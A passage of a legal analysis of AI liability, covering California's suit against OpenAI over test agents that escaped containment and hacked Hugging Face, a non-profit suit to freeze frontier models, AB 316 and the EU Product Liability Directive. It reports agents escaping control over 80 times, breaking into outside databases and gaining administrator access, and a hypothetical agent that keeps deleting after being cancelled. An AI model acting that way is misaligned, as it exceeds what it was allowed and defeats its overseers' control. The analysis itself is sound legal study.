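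OpenAI's objection that it was singled out could also help or hurt its case. It may show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a common practice can still be careless, and if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. If they identified it only afterwards, the objection helps OpenAI.

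### What counts as one of the 80

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening paragraphs paraphrase this admission without quoting it or defining loss of control. If OpenAI reported that its agents went outside their permitted boundaries, "lost control" may be the state's description rather than OpenAI's.

Sources also differ on the number and on what it counts. Bonta's press release gives "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire, and *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) says that agents "escaped containment" more than 80 times. *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents, Citing at Least 80 Loss-of-Control Events*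 (AiSeek, 2026) notes that the state also refers to at least 80 cyber-related events, which may not be the same set. These categories can differ because an agent can escape containment without attacking anyone, or disobey instructions without escaping.

The 80 are probably episodes rather than individual agents, because about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face alone.

Suppose an agent reached the internet and did nothing harmful in 50 of the 80 episodes, entered another OpenAI machine in 25, and broke into an outside system in five. Calling these "80 attacks" would badly mislead newspaper readers, but all 80 might count as losses of control under the EU code because people could not reliably direct the agents. None would meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report* if OpenAI regained control without extreme difficulty, and none would be reportable as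 a loss of control under SB 53 unless someone was injured.

The other incidents Bonta cites are similarly varied. They include unauthorised access to code databases and foreign government health databases, and agents gaining administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. An attack on OpenAI's own network may be good evidence of weak security even if it harmed nobody outside the company.

The complaint also uses "loss of control" for a much larger danger. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state can argue that small losses of control make a large one more likely, but the number 80 doesn't show by how much. The court would need to know how serious each episode was and how many tests OpenAI ran.

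The dates of the episodes, and when OpenAI learned of them, are just as important. If 60 of the episodes happened before July and OpenAI already knew about them, the attack was the latest in a series. If OpenAI found all of them by searching old logs in the autumn, they would be evidence of poor monitoring but not of what the company knew before the attack. OpenAI's records should settle this, but the state says it has not received them. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI failed to substantially comply. The complaint describes what the company did provide as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted communications.

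In court, OpenAI could not easily exclude its own admission as hearsay, but it could explain what the statement meant. Its witness at the August hearing had already declined to say whether the Hugging Face attack was a loss of control.

### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack

The phrase "the model acted on its own" can help a developer because it suggests that no reasonable person would have predicted the event. KQED reported that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called it "quite mind-blowing" that everything happened autonomously. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026) says the attack caught OpenAI officials unawares. If the attack surprised both Hugging Face and OpenAI, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to prevent it.

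But "loss of control" also names a danger that AI companies have discussed for years. OpenAI's May 2026 framework lists it as a risk category, and Bonta alleges that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so OpenAI can't plausibly claim that no one had thought of the danger.

Bonta responds to the description of the AI as "rogue" by arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that these models do not behave predictably. The two claims are compatible because legal foreseeability generally depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not every step that led to it. For example, a farmer who leaves a gate open can foresee that a bull might get out and hurt someone, even without knowing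 which road it will take.

The argument is therefore about how specifically to describe the harm. OpenAI would prefer a detailed description, in which about 700 separate agents used an improvised message board to attack another company for answers to a test they had already mostly solved. Few people would have predicted that. The attack looks much less surprising in the general terms the state would prefer, which are that agents trained to hack, with their safeguards off, escaped and hacked someone.

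The state's description is closer to the usual legal question, but its best evidence is what happened in May and June, not the old warnings. A general warning shows that OpenAI knew such an event was possible, not that it was likely in a particular test. The Georgia court drew a similar distinction in *Walters*, where knowing that ChatGPT sometimes fabricates did not amount to knowing that it would invent a lawsuit against one man. In the Hugging Face case, however, models had already reached the open internet from the test environment in May, and an alert in June did not stop the test. These were signs of a specific failure that OpenAI could still have acted on.

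OpenAI's surprise does little to rebut this evidence, because the question is what a reasonable developer would have anticipated. The company may have been surprised partly because it was not monitoring the agents. Its best defense is probably that the earlier escapes had seemed harmless, so nobody could reasonably have inferred that the next one would become an attack on another company. The strength of that defense would depend on how the staff who saw the May and June signals interpreted them.

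The Unfair Competition Law does not formally require foreseeability, so the state might win its claim about misleading statements even if the attack was unforeseeable. Foreseeability matters more to the nuisance claim, where knowledge of the hazard can help show that OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable. It would matter most if Hugging Face or another victim sued for negligence.

Using a company's warnings about loss of control as evidence may discourage publication less than using its disclaimers about fabrication would, because SB 53 and the EU code already require the largest developers to assess and describe loss of control. Even a company that published no warnings would have internal messages that the other side could demand in court.

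### The limits of AB 316

Wells quotes Bonta telling reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." California had already put a version of this idea into law with AB 316, in force since January 2026. The law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose a warehouse company uses an agent to order supplies, and the agent breaks into a competitor's account to check prices. If the competitor sues, neither the warehouse company nor the developer can defend itself by saying that the agent made the decision alone. The law covers both because users could otherwise blame the system as easily as developers could.

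Under AB 316, the competitor still has to prove each element of its claim, such as carelessness and loss, so no one is automatically liable. The law also expressly lets defendants present other defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

Under AB 316, OpenAI cannot avoid responsibility simply by arguing that the agents acted autonomously. It can still cite their autonomy to argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen the attack. Most of the evidence for the two arguments would be the same.

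In a negligence case, OpenAI could also try to shift part of the blame to others, for example by arguing that a victim had protected its systems badly. It could not assign a share of fault to the agents, because the exception covers only people and organisations.

Bonta may have difficulty using AB 316 at all. The law refers to harm that the AI allegedly caused to the plaintiff. The plaintiff here is the People of the State of California, while the clearest harm was to Hugging Face. The state can reply that a public nuisance by definition harms the public, which the state represents. That argument is weaker for the claim about misleading statements, because OpenAI's staff made them. A lawsuit by Hugging Face would fit the law's wording much better.

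The practical effect of AB 316 may be modest. It mainly saves claimants the cost of litigating whether a machine can be a separate wrongdoer. Courts had no obvious reason to accept that argument before AB 316, and the Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected a similar one about a chatbot without a special law.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

Four days before Bonta sued, four non-profits asked the same court to stop several AI companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). This is a much more drastic request than Bonta's. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), joined by Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants.

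The groups define loss of control even more loosely than the state does, as events in which AI models "acted without human intervention". They say that reports of such events and autonomous cyberattacks grew from dozens to thousands. Taken literally, the definition would include an email assistant that sends a reminder at the time its owner chose. The groups' examples are more worrying, but very different from one another. They allege that agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, got around a paywall to see vote counts in Georgia, and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The false report would also be a fabrication, and it would have done its damage without any hacking.

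Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems build ever better versions of themselves
- trying to create artificial general intelligence (AI that is broadly as smart as people) or superintelligence
- putting advanced AI into use despite a risk of catastrophe
- putting AI into use that breaks into other people's computers
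- putting AI into use that its developer may be unable to contain

No California statute plainly forbids developing artificial general intelligence, so the groups need another basis for calling it illegal, and they seem to rely on public nuisance. Swenson reports that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, which resembles the definition of nuisance in California's Civil Code. The hacking claim fits existing law more easily, but California's computer crime statute generally requires knowing access, and a court would have to decide whether an AI agent's knowledge can be attributed to its developer.

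Much of the case rests on what company leaders have said. The groups quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

These remarks are good evidence that the leaders had thought about disaster, but much weaker evidence that a particular practice will cause it. Altman made his more than a decade ago, and Amodei's figure concerns the future of AI in general. It doesn't separate loss of control from other dangers such as deliberate misuse, or show how much the danger would fall if five companies stopped work. The state's allegations about ignored warnings in a particular test are less dramatic, but a court can check them against logs and messages.

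Unlike Bonta, the groups are private claimants, so to sue under the Unfair Competition Law they must also have lost money or property because of the practice. According to Swenson, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled in a case against the insurer Aetna that diverting resources can meet this requirement if the organisation spent them responding to the practice and not just preparing to sue. The groups can seek an injunction, but only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties.

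An injunction halting the development of frontier models would be hard to obtain. The judge would have to decide which models count as new, and weigh possible catastrophe against the medical and scientific uses the companies would cite. California courts also sometimes decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex economic policy. In the state's case, a judge could instead issue narrower orders, such as requiring OpenAI to isolate its test environments or keep its monitors on.

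Florida sued OpenAI in June and later asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, Bot Mutiny reports, and eight more states sued in October. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If that case and the non-profits' case both went ahead, the companies would face claims that they were moving too fast and that they had conspired to slow down.

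As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on California's or the non-profits' claims. It is therefore undecided whether OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, whether its assurances were deceptive, and whether any of the 80 episodes was a loss of control in a legally relevant sense.

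## The EU Product Liability Directive and defective AI

California's case against OpenAI relies on laws much older than today's AI, whereas the EU has rewritten its law on defective products with AI in mind. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage that defective products cause, however careful the manufacturers were, and it counts software as a product. Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the 1985 directive, which the new one replaces.

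The new rules cover products first placed on the EU market, or first put into commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither directive, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected it. A chatbot released in 2025 stays under the old rules. However, the recitals, the explanatory introduction to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), treat a substantially modified product as new, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. A company that replaces the model inside an old chatbot may therefore bring it under the new rules.

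### Progress in the member states

A directive takes effect through national laws, and the 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished doing so with less than four months to go. Twelve other states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. It reported no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

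Germany has since passed its law, which the Bundestag approved on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In Austria, public comment on the justice ministry's draft closed on 12 November, and parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. At least four countries are therefore ready, but Austria almost certainly is not.

People injured in a country that has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. National courts must read their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that isn't enough, the injured person may have to sue the state for missing the deadline.

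### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires. A court asks what the public at large may expect, so neither the victim's own hopes nor the developer's internal targets settle the matter. It must consider all the circumstances. The directive lists nine, and these matter most for AI:

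- how the company presents the product, and how people can be expected to use it
- any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release
- legal safety requirements, including those for cybersecurity
- recalls and other safety interventions by an authority or a company

Nothing in the list concerns what a system was trying to do or whether it deceived anyone. A claimant has to show that the product was less safe than it should have been, but not that the failure was a confabulation, misalignment or scheming. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

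Warnings protect a company less than they did in *Walters*. A manufacturer can't make an unsafe product safe by listing everything that might go wrong, and it can't exclude its liability in the terms of service. How a product is presented still matters, so a prominent notice might lower the level of safety people can expect from a general writing assistant. It would have little effect for an app that a company sells as a source of medical advice.

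A recall is relevant evidence but doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective, which reduces the legal risk for companies that withdraw a dangerous model. A better product on the market doesn't prove a defect by itself either, so a claimant would need more evidence than a rival model's lower hallucination rate.

The directive does not make clear how to judge a product that is nearly always right. If one bottle of lemonade in a million explodes, that bottle is defective and the others are fine. But all customers of an AI model use the same one, and it fails only on some occasions. A court that judged only the harmful answer would find a defect in almost every case where a fabrication caused injury, whereas one that judged the whole model might accept that a model giving one dangerous answer in a million is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. Judging the whole model fits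 the directive's wording better, since the model is the product and the answer is its output. It would also make error rates important evidence.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Articles 9 and 10 make this easier, first by helping the claimant get evidence. Once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can require the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, logs and earlier complaints. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

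Under the recitals, this evidence includes documents the company has to create by compiling or classifying what it already holds. An AI developer might have to compile a table of every similar failure in its records. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated to August 2026) found that Denmark's draft expressly allows such orders, while Finland's limits them to how a company presents existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing.

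A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence. It must do the same if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption of defectiveness covers breaches of "mandatory" safety requirements, so ignoring NIST's profile or a European standard doesn't trigger it, though a claimant can still use the text as evidence of what safety people may expect. The Directive's recitals give the example of a product that lacks a logging function required by law. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems should count as mandatory, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. By postponing them, the EU also delayed an easier way for people injured by such systems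 to prove a defect.

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. An agent that wipes a disk when asked to rename a file would probably qualify too. A fluent false answer is harder to call an obvious malfunction, because it looks like any other answer and a developer could quote NIST's description of confabulation as a "natural result" of how the models work.

The court also presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with the defect. Under the recitals, courts should decide this mainly from similar cases. A shared name for a failure can help the claimant here. If hospitals have recorded 40 injuries under the heading of fabricated drug doses, the claimant can show what such a defect typically does more easily than if each hospital had described its cases differently.

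If a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, for example because of technical complexity, they have to show only that the defect or link is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI system works. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden use less demanding language than "excessive". Those versions might not survive a challenge, because the directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

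### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer is not liable under Article 11 if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. A developer's failure to read research on hallucination would therefore not be a defence.

The relevant period can also be long. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while it was under the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can update the product. The recital on this defence mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a company can't keep relying on what nobody knew at launch, though it might argue from the "or" that the first date is enough. If researchers publish a flaw in June and the company could have fixed it by update,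 the defence should not cover an injury the flaw causes in September.

A claimant might argue that no developer could call fabrication, misalignment or loss of control undiscoverable, because all three appear in official texts and developers' own documents. A developer would answer that knowing about a kind of failure is different from being able to find the particular flaw that caused an injury.

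Courts disagreed about a similar argument under the 1985 directive. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded, because the danger of such bottles was known, even if no inspection could have found the fault in that one. The English High Court took the same approach in 2001 to blood infected with hepatitis C. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence for blood carrying HIV at a stage when no test could detect it.

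The German and English approach is more persuasive, because a company that knows of a danger can still decide whether to sell the product and insure against the injuries. Under it, the defence fails for ordinary fabrication, since NIST described the problem in 2024 and Kalai and colleagues explained in 2025 why it happens. Developers can't predict which answer will be false, but the defence also failed for the bottler, who couldn't predict which bottle would explode.

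Developers have a somewhat better argument when the defect is goal-directed misbehaviour, because a paper about what models might do is weaker evidence of a known danger than a record of injuries. Suppose an agent with Mythos 5's misalignment had hurt a consumer. Anthropic's pre-release checks had missed how severe the misalignment was, and the company could have argued that no existing test would have revealed this. But it later built exercises that did, and a court might ask why nobody could have built them earlier. Showing that the usual tests missed the defect would not be enough, because the defence requires that the defect could not have been discovered.

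A developer that publishes a failure mode can therefore lose this defence, but staying silent rarely preserves it, because other people's research also counts. Nine of the states that Freeman and colleagues examined keep the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft omits it, so a victim in Finland might win compensation for an injury that would go uncompensated in Germany.

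### A fabricated dose

Suppose that in 2027 a man pays for an app that answers questions about medicines. He asks what to do after missing a heart tablet, and the app generates a made-up instruction to take three at once. He collapses, spends a week in hospital and loses a month's wages.

The claimant's first obstacle is a sentence in the directive's recitals saying that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The app's maker could argue that the app's answer was also only wrong advice.

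The man could reply that he is suing over the software. An e-book reader displays what an author wrote, while this app generated the instruction itself, and the recitals state that software can cause damage "through its execution". The Munich court reasoned similarly when it treated AI Overviews as Google's own statements. His argument is good because the company sold the app to give this kind of advice. It would be weaker against a general chatbot. If courts treated everything a chatbot writes as information, however, the directive would cover hardly any fabrications.

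If he overcomes that obstacle, the rest of the claim is easier. People may expect a medicines app not to invent dangerous doses, and a notice to "check important information" would not change that. He could ask for the app's logs and its test results on missed doses. If the app counts as a medical device and breached medical device law, a court could also presume that it was defective. A doctor can explain how three tablets caused the collapse.

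The company that sells the app is liable, and so is the developer of the model inside it if the model itself was defective. The injured man can claim the full amount from either. The model's developer could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design. Compensation would include his hospital bills and lost wages, and payment for pain if national law allows it. A court could reduce the amount if he carelessly ignored the leaflet in the box, but not because a pharmacist also missed the mistake.

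### Deleted photographs and lost savings

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to free up space on her laptop, and it deletes eleven years of family photographs along with the online backup. The agent may have misread her request, or freed the space in a way she did not want. It may also have carried on after she pressed cancel, which would be a loss of control. Her claim is the same in each case because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data.

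Her compensation depends on the cost of getting the photographs back. If a specialist restores them for €900, she can claim €900. If she finds another copy at no cost, she has probably lost nothing that the directive compensates. If the photographs are gone for good, there is no restoration bill, and most of her loss is sentimental. National law determines whether she can claim anything for that, so permanent loss, the worst outcome for her, could cost the company the least.

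The directive excludes data that people use even partly for work. If she is a freelance designer, she can't claim for any of the pictures that are in her portfolio. But physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work, so the laptop itself would be covered if the agent had damaged it.

If the agent had published the photographs instead of deleting them, she would need data protection law, because a leak does not destroy data. If it had lost €8,000 of her savings in a bad trade, she could not recover the money under the directive, because pure financial loss does not trigger liability. Financial losses that result from an injury or from destroyed data do count, so if the agent deleted the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet worth €8,000, she could arguably claim the full value.

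ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies selling agents under their own brand are likewise liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses an agent causes, a practice the directive would not prevent.

The directive also doesn't cover damage to reputation. If a chatbot falsely calls someone a murderer, that person can't claim under the directive for lost standing, but a medically recognised depressive illness caused by the accusation would count as personal injury. The company would then presumably argue that the accusation was information rather than a product.

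Companies can't claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of the July attack. Even if it could claim, it would face another difficulty because the main model involved had never reached the market, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it neither placed on the market nor put into service.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive leaves to national law

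The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with fault-based claims. Claimants would still have had to show that somebody was careless, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Both consumers and companies could have used these rules, including for purely financial losses where national law already recognised such claims.

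The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also saw no prospect of agreement on the text.

Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend on contracts, on special laws such as the GDPR, and on each country's fault rules, which differ considerably. In Germany, someone who carelessly causes a purely financial loss usually isn't liable for it unless there was a contract, while French law is more open to such claims.

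If an agent deletes a small firm's customer records, the firm may have to find out whether the model's developer, the company that built the agent or the employee who set it up made the mistake, and then prove that one of them was careless. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. Official descriptions of failures matter more in a case like this than in a product liability claim, because the firm could use the agent maker's safety documents as evidence of carelessness.

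### Whether the new rules suit AI

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law. Stanciuc quotes the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak as saying that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in a house, and that the manufacturer has to pay. The comparison suits AI that injures people, which the new Product Liability Directive already treats much like the charger. Her stronger point is that liability should extend to testing and development, where the summer's break-ins happened. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

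The centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That is an argument against more duties for developers, but the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation.

A better objection is the cost to small companies. Januschewsky, who was about to test a first app with outside users, considers the new liability more important than the AI Act for small businesses that build software. These businesses face the same strict liability as the largest developers. The directive lets a small company that makes a software component have its business customer agree not to recover compensation from it, but the injured person can still claim against the small company. Freeman and colleagues found that the German and Slovak draft laws had left this provision out. Germany explained that ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

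A 2026 letter to The Irish Times, *Revised EU directive could protect against some AI risks*, points out that nobody can guarantee that an AI system is correct or test it fully in advance. Consumers can see this as a reason to make the manufacturer pay for harm, since they can't test the system either and don't profit from selling it. Developers could answer that this liability might force them to remove useful features, such as medical answers that help far more people than they harm.

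Strict liability handles this problem better than negligence does, because a company can keep a useful feature, pay for the few injuries it causes and spread the cost across its customers. But that works only if insurers can estimate how often injuries will happen, and at first they will have little experience on which to base those estimates. The Commission must report on the directive's costs and benefits by December 2030, including whether companies can buy product liability insurance.
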